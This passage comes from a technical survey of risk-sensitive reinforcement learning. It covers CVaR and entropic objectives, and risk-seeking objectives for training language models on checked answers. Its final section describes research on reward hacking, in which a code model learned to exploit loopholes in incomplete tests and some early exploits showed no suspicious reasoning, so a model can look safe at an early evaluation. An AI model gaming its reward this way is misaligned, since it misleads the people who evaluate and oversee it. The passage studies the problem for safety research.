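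They tested this on a smaller version of the maze, in which the cautious and neutral policies differ mainly near the start. The ordinary CVaR gradient was zero most of the time, and the agent failed. The mixture, which had a ready-made neutral policy, learned the long path. On two simulated walking robots, the ordinary CVaR agents stayed near their starting point, while the mixtures walked away from a region with noisy rewards.

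The method works best when cautious and neutral actions agree in most states. Mead and colleagues tested it on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, with a noisy bonus averaging 70 points for landing on the right. The cautious policy should have landed on the left, but the mixture converged to the neutral policy, which landed on the right. Training the neutral policy in advance can also cause problems. When Luo and colleagues did this on their own version of Lunar Lander and then froze the policy, the mixture ended up less cautious than it should have been. They suggest that the neutral policy had been trained too little on the states along the cautious route.

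#### Capping returns

Mead and colleagues keep every episode but cap its return R at C, replacing R with min(R, C). This applies a concave utility function to the whole return. Since min(R, C) equals C − max(C − R, 0), maximising the average capped return means minimising the average shortfall below C. CVaR's formula contains the same shortfall, with y in place of C. If C is the α-quantile of returns under the best CVaR policy, a policy that maximises the average capped return also maximises CVaR.

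Capping prevents the stall because a successful episode still has a higher return than a failed one, no matter how many failed episodes have the same return. But the right cap depends on the best policy, which the agent doesn't know, so the algorithm moves the cap part of the way towards the current policy's α-quantile after each update. For a stuck agent, that quantile is the return of a failed episode, and a cap at that level would make all returns equal. To prevent this, the experimenter also sets a minimum cap, for example slightly above the return for doing nothing.

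Mead and colleagues also tested capping on a harder version of the Guarded Maze, without the 32-step limit on penalties. An agent that fails now loses about 160 points, so the short path has a better CVaR than wandering, and an agent can get stuck doing either. They also tested CVaR-PPO, which applies PPO to the worst fraction α of episodes. PPO is a standard policy gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. They ran each method six times.

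| Method | Long path | Short path | Never reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

CVaR-PPO uses a learned value estimate in place of the quantile, so tied returns don't automatically make its gradient zero. But it still discards the successful episodes, and it failed in four of six runs.

The results for return capping depended heavily on the minimum cap. The runs in the table used −151, just above the return for doing nothing. With a minimum of −3.7, the theoretically correct cap, agents tended to settle on the short path. Mead and colleagues suggest that a low cap lets the agent explore routes of different lengths at first, because every route with a return above the cap counts equally. On Lunar Lander, a minimum based on the return for doing nothing did not work consistently. Mead and colleagues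 based it on the neutral policy's CVaR instead, and finding that value took another 400,000 training steps.

#### Adding quantile gradients

CVaR is also the average of all the quantiles of the return below α. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, therefore maximise

(1 − ω) · CVaR + ω · (average of the quantiles below α)

The two terms are equal, so the objective is the same for every ω between 0 and 1, but the agent estimates their gradients differently. It uses the worst episodes for the first term, as before, and learned quantiles of the future return in each state for the second. It can update these quantiles from every step of every episode.

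For each episode, the agent draws a starting quantile level between 0 and α. After each reward, it calculates the return it still needs and finds the matching quantile level in the next state. An action gets a positive weight if the chance of a return below the current estimate is smaller than that level. Successful episodes can therefore reinforce the actions that led to them.

Luo and Delage compared this method with the ordinary CVaR gradient, return capping and other methods over ten runs per task. In a small maze, the ordinary CVaR agent failed. Return capping gave high returns but didn't always find the cautious path, while the new method quickly settled on it. On Lunar Lander, where landing on the right added only noise, the new method was the only one that landed on the left almost every time.

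The maze comparison may be unfair to return capping, because Luo and Delage gave it the theoretically correct cap, which had worked badly in Mead and colleagues' mazes. Luo and Delage also have not proved that the new method's quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting policy. They suggest reducing ω to zero during training, which restores the convergence guarantee of the ordinary CVaR gradient. That guarantee doesn't rule out a plateau, so the quantile term has to get the agent past it before ω reaches zero.

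### Why the entropic gradient does not vanish

The entropic objective gives every episode a positive factor, exp(βR), so it never excludes an episode completely, but the factor can be tiny. Suppose a task gives a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and the agent succeeds in 1% of episodes. At β = −0.1, a failure has a factor of 1 and a success has a factor of 0.000045.

These factors make the agent seem almost as blind as a CVaR agent, but the gradient depends on the difference between them. After subtracting the average and dividing by β, as in the entropic gradient with a baseline, the weights are:

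| Agent | Failure | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −1 | 99 |
| Entropic, β = −0.1 | −0.1 | 10 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The entropic agent's average update is about a tenth the size of the neutral agent's, but a larger step size can offset this. The CVaR agent's update is zero at any step size unless fewer than 5% of the episodes in a batch happen to fail.

The entropic agent is much less able than the neutral agent to tell a good success from a mediocre one. If some successful episodes return 60 and others 100, their weights differ by only about 0.025, compared with 40 for the neutral agent. At β = −1, the difference is so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. As long as most episodes fail, the entropic agent learns to reach the goal but very little about how to reach it well.

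None of these maze experiments included an entropic agent, but a rough calculation suggests that one would keep learning in the original Guarded Maze. At β = −0.015, the certainty equivalent is about −1 for the short path, 2 for the long path and −32 for wandering. The factors exp(βR) are 1.6 for wandering and 0.97 for the long path, so both types of episode affect the update. The agent could still spend a long time on the short path, as in the 100-armed bandit, because it starts out taking that path far more often. A much more negative β would not work, because at −1/32 or below the exponentially distributed fines make the short path's certainty equivalent minus infinity.

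### Telling caution from slow or stalled learning

An agent that avoids a risky route and earns little may have found the best policy for its objective, may still be learning, or may be stuck. Its behaviour can look the same in all three cases.

| Case | Can another policy score higher on the agent's own objective? | Gradient over many batches | Effect of more training or larger steps |
|---|---|---|---|
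| Cautious best policy | No | Zero on average | No lasting improvement |
| Slow learner | Yes | Small, with a consistent direction | The objective rises |
| Stuck learner | Yes | Zero, or no consistent direction | No lasting improvement |

An experimenter can test whether a policy is the best one by looking for another that scores higher on the same cautious objective. Candidates can come from a hand-written rule, another algorithm or a different starting point. In the Guarded Maze, the long path has a CVaR of −7, so an agent with a CVaR of −32 has not found the best policy. The server agent that always ran eight machines also fails this test, because CeSoR achieved a lower CVaR cost. If the search finds nothing better, the agent's policy may still not be the best, because the search may have missed the same policies the agent did.

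To check whether an agent is still learning slowly, an experimenter can continue training from the current policy, with both the original step size and a larger one, and measure the agent's own objective rather than its average return, which can fall while CVaR improves. The experimenter can also average the gradient over two separate sets of batches. If the two averages point in roughly the same direction, the agent still has something to learn. In Luo and Delage's experiments on a pendulum-balancing task, the ordinary CVaR agent learned more slowly than the others but became strongly risk-averse. The cautious agent in the earlier success-probability example was also a slow learner, because its gradient was small but never zero.

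The most direct test for a stuck learner is to record how often the worst αN returns in a batch are identical, and what the discarded episodes earned. Frequent ties alongside much better discarded episodes indicate blindness to success. The experimenter can then temporarily raise α or cap the returns, then restore the original objective. If the agent moves to a policy with a higher CVaR and stays there, the earlier policy was on a plateau. If it returns to its old behaviour, the result is ambiguous, because the temporary change may have led it to the risk-neutral policy instead of the best cautious one.

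An agent that always gets the best possible return has a zero gradient, so a zero gradient alone doesn't prove that an agent is stuck. Momentum can also keep changing the policy after the gradient has vanished, which means an agent whose policy is still changing may not be learning. If an agent stalled because it lost its exploration noise too early, the discarded episodes contain no successes, so reweighting them won't help.

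## Risk-seeking objectives in training language models

Whereas a CVaR agent stops learning because it ignores its successes, language models trained on checked answers can learn so much from their common successes that they stop producing rare ones. Several research groups have tried to fix this with risk-seeking objectives. Most of their experiments score answers as right or wrong, which makes the effect of the risk parameter β easy to calculate.

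### Training on checked answers

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model writes several answers to each prompt, such as a maths problem, and a program checks them. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. The model is the policy, and each whole answer counts as one action.

The standard method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), uses the average reward of all answers to the same prompt as its baseline. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The original version also divides these weights by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every weight is zero.

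Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers to a prompt is correct. If the model solves the prompt with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@1 is single-try accuracy. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a known problem with GRPO training, which can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k below its value before training.

Suppose a model solves one prompt 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. If training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%, average pass@1 rises from 26% to 48%, but average pass@100 falls from 93% to 55%.

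One cause is that all prompts share the same model. With 16 answers per batch, a prompt solved 2% of the time gets no correct answer in 72% of batches, and so produces no update. Meanwhile, updates for easier prompts still change the model and can make the rare solution less likely.

Training also reduces the variety of answers to a single prompt. Suppose the model has two correct ways of solving a problem and uses one 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time. It samples the common one 30 times as often, so training reinforces it 30 times as often, and the rare one can even lose probability. A risk-seeking objective does not directly prevent this, because all correct answers to a prompt have the same reward and hence the same weight at any β.

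### Why risk-seeking means favouring hard prompts

When a single prompt has only two possible rewards, no utility function can change how policies rank, so β can affect only how the model learns. The ranking can change when one model has to answer many prompts.

For one prompt, the entropic objective is the same as in the earlier example with a single success probability,

(1/β) log(1 + p(exp(β) − 1))

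and training maximises the average of this quantity over prompts. Its slope in p is

c(p) = (exp(β) − 1) / (β(1 + p(exp(β) − 1)))

In that example the slope affected only the speed of learning, but here it also determines how much an improvement on one prompt counts relative to an improvement on another. The denominator grows from β at p = 0 to β · exp(β) at p = 1, so the slope is exp(β) times as large for a prompt the model almost never solves as for one it almost always solves. This ratio is 7.4 at β = 2 and 55 at β = 4.

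Suppose training can lead to either of two models, which differ on an easy prompt and a hard one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the easy prompt | 95% | 80% |
| Success on the hard prompt | 5% | 15% |
| Average success | 50% | 47.5% |
| Average objective at β = 4 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Average objective at β = −4 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Average pass@10 | 70% | 90% |

A risk-neutral or cautious objective ranks model A higher, and the risk-seeking one ranks model B higher.

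This reversal depends on taking the logarithm separately for each prompt. Without the logarithm, or with a single logarithm taken after averaging over all prompts, the objective depends only on average success, and model A scores higher at every β. The term "risk-seeking" is slightly misleading here because, for positive β, the objective is concave in p and so favours even success rates across prompts, much as a concave utility function favours even outcomes.

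Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular training methods each maximise the average over prompts of an increasing function h(p), and differ in which function they use. For the plain policy gradient, h(p) is p. It is close to log p for a method that learns only from correct answers, and close to the arcsine of √p for GRPO when it divides by the standard deviation. The entropic objective adds another family of such functions.

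Davis and Recht point out that if the model is flexible enough to solve every prompt with certainty, doing so is best for every h. The choice of h then affects only the path of learning, and they see no general reason to prefer any h to plain p. The argument is correct, but real training seldom reaches this optimum. If a model has limited capacity, or training stops early, it may have to give up some success on one prompt to gain it on another, and h determines how much loss on one is acceptable for a given gain on the other.

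### RS-GRPO

Jiang and colleagues turned the weights from their 100-armed bandit into a training method for language models, called RS-GRPO. For a group of N answers with rewards r₁ to r_N, answer i gets the weight

A_i = (1/β) · (exp(βr_i) / ((1/N) Σ exp(βr_j)) − 1)

Nothing else in the training procedure has to change. With right-or-wrong rewards, the weight equals the usual difference between r_i and the group average, multiplied by the slope c(p), with the fraction of correct answers in the group substituted for p. Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* that this holds exactly for any group size.

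The method strengthens the update from a rare success and weakens the update from a rare failure. At β = 2, a single correct answer among 16 gets a weight of 2.14 instead of 0.94, while a single wrong answer among 16 gets −0.43 instead of −0.94.

Jiang and colleagues trained five models on maths problems and tested them on six benchmarks, most of them from competitions. The table gives averages over the six for three of the models, as percentages, with pass@1 before pass@32.

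| Model and training data | Base model | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 4.9 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

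RS-GRPO improved pass@32 by 1.6 to 5 points over GRPO, and pass@1 by up to 2.6 points. With more than 256 tries per problem, GRPO scored below the base model for all three of these models, while RS-GRPO scored above it.

The other two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, still fell below their base models at large k. On the MATH500 benchmark, Llama's pass@1 rose from 50.4% before training to 56.8% after GRPO and 59.9% after RS-GRPO, but its pass@32 fell from 89.6% to 78.4% and 83.8%, respectively. The risk-seeking weights thus recovered about half of the coverage lost under GRPO. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from where these models started.

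#### Speed, variety or ability

Jiang and colleagues compared RS-GRPO at β = 0, 2, 4 and 8 on the two Qwen2.5-Math models. As β increased, the average training reward rose more slowly, but the models solved a larger share of the training problems at least once. The slope c(p) predicts both effects. For a prompt solved half the time, c(p) is 0.76 at β = 2, 0.48 at β = 4 and 0.25 at β = 8, so the model learns less from prompts of middling difficulty as β rises. A β of 2 gave the best balance. The researchers also tried lowering β during training, switching to the neutral objective partway through, and using a larger β for harder prompts, but none of these beat a fixed β of 2 on pass@1.

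They also compared GRPO and RS-GRPO problem by problem, with 1,024 answers to each. About 8% of problems that GRPO never solved rose to a success rate of up to 40% under RS-GRPO, while 3% moved the other way. Another 3% of problems dropped from a perfect score to between 60% and 100%, and 1% did the reverse. This is a smaller version of the trade-off in the example of models A and B.

The evidence for more varied reasoning is weaker. Jiang and colleagues found more distinct final answers after RS-GRPO training and took this as a sign of more diverse reasoning paths. But a competition problem normally has one correct final answer, so any additional answers are wrong. The higher pass@k is better evidence that the variety was useful.

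The gains in pass@1 are harder to explain. They may come from solving problems on which GRPO stopped improving, or from smaller updates on easy problems, which could prevent overfitting. Jiang and colleagues mention the second possibility. Training a risk-neutral agent with a suitably lower learning rate would help distinguish these explanations.

Yu and colleagues ran a close version of that control with *diffusion language models*, which start from masked text and fill in several words at a time. Their method used a larger β when more of the text was still masked. It still outperformed GRPO after they rescaled its weights to the same typical size as GRPO's, so a difference in overall step size can't explain the whole gain in their setting.

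On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Yu and colleagues' method raised pass@1 from 3.9% to 9.6% on AIME 2024 and from 2.4% to 8.3% on AIME 2025. Pass@64 rose by about 10 and 6.7 points, respectively. On a 4-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose by only 1.2 and 1.9 points, but pass@64 rose by 8.9 and 10. The size of these gains is less certain than their direction. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so 10 points of pass@64 amount to about three problems. Yu and colleagues also chose the training checkpoint and the schedule for β using the benchmark results, and their error bars cover repeated sampling from one trained model, not repeated training.

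### Training on pass@k itself

A more direct way to achieve a high pass@k is to maximise it. The slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k is k(1 − p)^(k−1), which is also larger for hard prompts but falls almost to zero for easy ones. The table compares how much weight each objective gives to progress on prompts of different difficulty. The last column is the most informative because a common factor only rescales the step size.

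| Objective | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% | Weight at 10% relative to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO with standard deviation | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Entropic, β = 2 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| Entropic, β = 4 | 8.7 | 2.1 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 7.7 |
| Pass@4 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 729 |
| log p | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 9 |

When pass@k is estimated from a finite group of answers, the training signal can vanish. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and k is 4. If only three are wrong, any four answers include a correct one, so the estimated pass@4 is already 100%. There is then no signal to raise the model's success rate from 81% to 95%.

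Jiang and colleagues compared RS-GRPO at β = 2 with pass@4 training on the DeepMath data. On the 7-billion-parameter model, RS-GRPO did better than two pass@4 methods with a single try and somewhat worse with 32. Its average pass@1 was 28.6%, compared with 26.2% and 26.3% for the pass@4 methods, and its pass@32 was 48.3%, compared with 51.0% and 49.8%.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a third method, PKPO, on the smaller model. It scored 16.7% and 36.6% on the two measures, compared with 21.3% and 42.0% for RS-GRPO. The version they tested never gives a wrong answer a negative weight, and they blame this for a rapid loss of randomness in the policy. Their explanation fits the earlier experiments by Chung and colleagues, in which a low baseline made agents commit too early. It also means that the result is weak evidence about whether pass@k is a good goal.

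### Maximising the logarithm of success

The last row of the table belongs to a method called MaxRL. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the average of log p over prompts. The logarithm can be expanded as

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

where (1 − p)^k is the chance that k tries all fail. Its gradient is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, plus a third that of pass@3, and so on. This combines the emphasis on rare successes with a signal that never disappears on easy prompts.

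MaxRL is also the limit of the entropic objective for large β. When p · exp(β) is much larger than 1, the entropic objective is close to 1 + (log p)/β, which gives models the same ranking as log p.

In its simplest form, the method averages the gradient over only the correct answers, whereas a plain policy gradient divides by the total number of answers. With N answers per prompt, the average update exactly follows the first N terms of the expansion, so sampling more answers changes the objective as well as reducing noise. N also limits how much weight a hard prompt can get, because the slope of the first N terms cannot exceed N.

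Tajwar and colleagues trained a small language model for up to 50 passes through GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. GRPO and RLOO (a plain policy gradient whose baseline is the average reward of the other answers to the same problem) reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL was behind at that point, but it overtook them after about 30 passes and ended higher. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both GRPO and the base model in seven of eight tests.

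A maze experiment suggests that the gain can go beyond preserving variety. The model trained for 9,000 updates on a million different mazes, so it did not have to repeat any. RLOO with 128 attempts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, even on pass@1. Since RLOO maximises pass@1, its training had not found the best policy for its own objective.

The theoretical case for MaxRL is less convincing than the experiments. Tajwar and colleagues present log p as the principled choice because statisticians fit models by maximising the logarithm of the probability of the data. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, object that the classical guarantees for this procedure assume a fixed source of data, whereas a language model in training generates its own data, which change with every update. Davis and Recht similarly object that log p is a true likelihood only if a prompt has a single correct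 answer. The logarithm may be a useful weighting even if it is not uniquely justified.

#### Rewards with more than two values

When answers are scored on a scale instead of marked right or wrong, a model can get stuck on a mediocre answer, as in the 100-armed bandit. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) extend MaxRL to such scores. For rewards between 0 and 1, they take the logarithm of the probability that the reward exceeds a threshold, average it over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and maximise the result. This gives the most weight to thresholds that the model rarely exceeds.

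In their clearest test, a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote C++ programs to make them run faster. The reward was 0 for a wrong program and the speedup over the original for a correct one, so copying the original gave a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were correct and faster.

Models trained with GRPO and RLOO soon learned to copy. Over 98% of their programs were correct, but their average reward was just below 1. On new problems, the best of 1,024 attempts reached an average speedup of 0.98 for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO. The model trained with the new method wrote more incorrect programs, but its average reward was 2.92, and the best of its 1,024 attempts reached an average speedup of 7.7.

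RLOO aims to maximize average reward, but its final average was only about a third of what another policy obtained. As in the robot navigation task, a difference in goals can't explain this gap. RLOO was stuck at a poor policy, or at least on a long plateau. All methods had the same training budget, and the new method was still improving when the budget ran out.

The benefit of a risk-seeking objective depends on how rare success is at the start. In text mazes where the initial model found a shortest path in about 1% of attempts, the risk-neutral and risk-seeking methods performed similarly. As the initial rate fell towards 0.01%, only the risk-seeking method still learned reliably. With 16 attempts per maze and a success rate of 0.01%, only about one batch in 600 contains a shortest path, so the model also depended on partial credit for paths that came close.

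### Searching for one excellent solution

Some tasks need only one very good answer, such as a faster program or a better mathematical construction. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a language model on one such problem and keep the best solution it produces, so the quality of the average attempt doesn't matter. Their method, TTT-Discover, uses the entropic objective with a positive β and often starts new attempts from good earlier solutions.

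They found it hard to choose a fixed β. Early in training, attempts differ widely, and a large β lets a few of them dominate and makes learning unstable. Later, improvements are tiny and a moderate β barely registers them. TTT-Discover therefore recalculates β for each group of attempts. Attempt n gets the share q_n = exp(βr_n) / Σ exp(βr_m) of the total weight, and β is the value for which

Σ q_n log(N q_n) = log 2

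where N is the number of attempts. The left side measures how far the shares are from equal. It would be log 2 if half of the attempts shared all the weight equally.

Suppose 63 of 64 attempts get the same reward and one gets a higher reward. If the difference is 1, the rule sets β to about 3.4, and if it is 0.01, to about 340. The better attempt gets 31% of the weight in both cases. With β fixed at 2, it would get 10.5% in the first case and 1.6% in the second, almost the same as the 1.56% it would get under equal weighting. The entropic objective has always had the drawback of depending on the units of reward. The rule also removes this dependence, because multiplying all rewards by 100 divides β by 100.

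At a fixed β, the factor 1/β in front of the objective only changes the step size. With an adaptive β, it would make the update for the small improvement in the example 100 times smaller than the update for the large one, undoing much of the rule's benefit. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave the factor out, but *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) includes it when restating their objective.

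Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a GPU programming contest, with 25,600 attempts per setting. A shorter running time is better, and the best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Starts from earlier solutions | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive β | Yes | 1,203 |
| Entropic, β = 2 | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
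| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

The risk-seeking objective helped only when attempts could build on earlier solutions, so that the search kept supplying better starting points. In that setting the choice of objective made a large difference, and training on average reward was hardly better than no training. The objective made almost no difference when attempts could not build on earlier solutions. Each figure is the best result of a run, so luck may account for part of the gaps, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve the weaker settings.

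For a single problem with a fixed starting point and a deterministic score, the best policy is to write the best solution every time, whatever the value of β. Since the entropic objective doesn't change that goal, it must have helped by improving learning, so that the model found better solutions within a limited number of attempts. The trained model is not necessarily more capable at anything else.

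### Risk-averse training

Jiang and colleagues tested only β values of zero or higher. With right-or-wrong rewards, a negative β would reverse the weights, so at β = −4 a prompt the model almost always solves would count 55 times as much as one it almost never solves. This weighting could make sense if every answer has to be right, because raising the success rate on a prompt from 95% to 99% increases the chance of 20 correct answers in a row from 36% to 82%, while raising it from 5% to 15% leaves that chance practically zero.

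The drawback would be slow learning on hard prompts, as for the cautious agent with a single success probability. CVaR would be worse still, because of blindness to success. At α = 0.05, a model would normally learn nothing from a prompt until it was already solving that prompt 95% of the time. *RiskPO* (2025) also applies risk measures to training on checked answers, building on earlier policy gradients for CVaR and quantiles. Any method of this kind has to avoid blindness to success.

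Caution has a clearer role when a model learns from comparisons between answers. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) scores an answer by applying a risk-averse entropic objective to its chances of being preferred to a range of alternatives. For example, one answer might have a 50% chance of being preferred to each alternative, while another has a 90% chance against half of them and a 10% chance against the rest. Both average 0.5, but at β = −4 the first scores 0.5 and the second only 0.26. Because these chances can take many values, a risk preference here can change which answer is best even for a single prompt.

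## Agents that look safe only early in training

A cautious agent may avoid a dangerous action halfway through training and take it by the end, even though β stays the same. Anyone who tests the agent only at the halfway point would wrongly conclude that it has a lasting preference for avoiding the action, when it is still learning.

An agent can look safe only early in training for at least three reasons. Researchers have found evidence for each in non-entropic agents. No published study appears to have tracked an entropic agent's unsafe behaviour throughout training, so the claims below about entropic agents are inferences from the mathematics.

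| Why the agent looks safe | What ends the safe period | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It allows for its own random mistakes | Exploration fades | Observed in risk-neutral agents; proved for small problems |
| It can't yet do the harm | It keeps learning | Ability before harm observed in language models; the role of caution inferred |
| The transformed reward makes an exploit less attractive | Small gains from the exploit add up | Observed for one bounded transformation; inferred for entropic agents |

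### Caution about the agent's own mistakes

Suppose an agent can walk along the edge of a cliff for a return of −10, or −110 if it falls. A detour gives −14 for sure. If q is the chance of falling, the edge route has an average return of −10 − 100q, so a risk-neutral agent prefers it once q drops below 4%. An agent with β = −0.05 values the edge route at

−10 − 20 · log(1 + q(exp(5) − 1))

and prefers it only once q drops below 0.15%.

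Suppose also that the environment is deterministic, so the agent falls only when exploration makes it step sideways. The edge route has ten steps. The chance of stepping sideways at each one is 10% at the start of training and halves every 1,000 episodes.

| Episode | Chance of falling | Value of the edge, neutral | Value of the edge, β = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | −75.1 | −101.5 |
| 4,000 | 6.1% | −16.1 | −56.0 |
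| 5,000 | 3.1% | −13.1 | −44.2 |
| 7,000 | 0.78% | −10.8 | −25.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | −10.1 | −12.7 |

If both agents choose paths using the actual current chance of falling, the neutral agent switches from the detour to the edge near episode 4,600 and the cautious agent switches near episode 9,400. An auditor who checked at episode 7,000 would see the neutral agent at the edge and the cautious agent on the detour, and would wrongly conclude that the cautious agent has a lasting preference for safety.

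The cautious agent's delay still prevents accidents during training. After switching, the neutral agent falls about 58 times in total and the cautious agent about twice. Fewer falls matter if the agent is a real robot, but they don't make the finished policy safer.

A risk-neutral agent can show the same temporary caution, as in the textbook cliff-walking task. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. *SARSA* updates each value towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the value of the best available action. When both agents explore at a constant rate, Q-learning learns the route along the cliff edge and sometimes falls off, while SARSA learns a longer, safer path and earns more reward during training. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows this difference with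 agents that act randomly 30% of the time.

*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives an even smaller example, with three states and no randomness in the environment. In one state, the first of two actions is worth 75.8 without exploration and the second is worth 74.9. If the agent explores half of the time, the second action becomes the better one, at 58.8 against 58.6, because the first leads to a state where a random action reduces the return.

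An agent like this solves a slightly different problem from the one its designer intended. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (2018) defines the best policy for an agent that must keep acting randomly at a given rate, and shows that it is the ordinary optimal policy of a modified environment. As exploration fades, the modified environment becomes the original one again, and the agent no longer has a reason to take the detour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same change in SARSA, whose values converge to those of the exploring policy if exploration stays constant and to the optimal values if it fades suitably.

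Singh and colleagues prove that SARSA reaches the best policy if its exploration rate approaches zero but it still tries every action infinitely often in every state it keeps visiting. The halving schedule in the cliff example breaks the second requirement. If each agent also tries its unfavoured route at the slip rate, the neutral agent can expect about six exploratory tries of the edge after episode 4,600, and the cautious agent only 0.2 after episode 9,400. An agent that had to learn from its own falls would probably never notice that the edge had become safe enough, and would stay on the detour as a stuck learner.

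Policy gradient agents usually learn how much to explore instead of following a schedule. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* found that a risk-averse update tends to reduce the noise in the agent's own actions, which could end this kind of caution sooner. But an agent that always takes the detour gets no practice at the edge, so its policy there may stay erratic and the edge may stay dangerous for it. The cliff example can't show which outcome is more common.

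### Dangers that remain after training

Randomness in the environment remains as the agent explores less, so caution about it can last. Suppose the cliff example also has wind that blows the agent off the edge in 1% of crossings, however carefully it walks. The neutral agent now switches to the edge near episode 5,000. The cautious agent never switches, because even without exploratory slips it values the edge at −28.1 and the detour at −14.

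The two agents end up on different routes when the permanent chance of falling is between 0.15% and 4%. Below that range both eventually choose the edge, and above it both keep to the detour. So whether caution lasts depends on how much danger would remain if the agent made no mistakes.

Marthe and colleagues calculated the best policies for a cliff task with random movements. At β = −10, the best policy stays away from the cliff and doesn't head for the goal. They calculated it from known transition probabilities, without exploration, so this caution can't be a by-product of early training. The grid-world agents that Granados and Pacheco trained at β = −1 also kept away from a cliff, but a snapshot of the trained policy doesn't show how its route changed during training.

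An agent's caution about its own mistakes can also last if it keeps making them after training. *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (2025) trained agents with other risk-sensitive objectives on the standard cliff task. Its risk-seeking agents had returns as low as −123, roughly a normal run plus one fall. Moves in the standard task are deterministic, so those falls presumably came from randomness left in the policies. An agent that will still act randomly after training has a good reason to stay away from the edge.

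### Harm that takes skill

Some harmful actions are difficult, and an agent that learns slowly will take longer to master them. Suppose two agents each do harm in a fifth of the episodes in which they succeed and never when they fail. In the earlier example with a single success probability, the agent with β = −4 succeeds in 1.4% of episodes when the neutral agent has reached 50%, so it does harm in about 0.3% of episodes and the neutral agent in 10%. The agent with β = −4 looks about 36 times safer at that point, but the two would do harm equally often if they had the same success rate.

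However, caution does not always slow learning. The mildly cautious agent that Liu and colleagues trained on Cart-Pole learned faster, and an agent like that could acquire a harmful skill sooner.

The best evidence that abilities can appear well before harm comes from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs. They based the reward on an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes and separately tracked the true score with a complete set.

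At each stage, the researchers asked the model about a fixed set of solutions. Two other models rated its replies on three abilities: judging whether a solution was correct, predicting whether the flawed tests would accept it, and explaining how it exploited a loophole. These abilities passed the researchers' threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103, in that order. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of answers in two successive evaluations, began only at about step 164. The true score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and later fell to 0.12, while the training reward rose to 0.86.

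At step 120, the model could already explain the loopholes, but an evaluator who looked only at its behaviour would have seen little sustained hacking. Beigi and colleagues did not train a cautious version. If they had, and it had taken twice as long to reach each stage, it would still have looked safe at step 200, when the original was already hacking often.

Early exploits may also happen without any visible plan. EleutherAI, a research group, trained a 20-billion-parameter model on examples of exploits and examined its reasoning as the exploits became more common. At an early checkpoint, the reasoning contained no exploit-related words in 62.5% of 56 successful exploits, compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits at a later one. The group describes the first exploits as looking "accidental". An absence of suspicious reasoning is therefore weak evidence of safety. These results are consistent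 with the order that Beigi and colleagues found, because they measured when hacking became frequent, not when it first occurred.

### Delayed exploitation of a flawed reward

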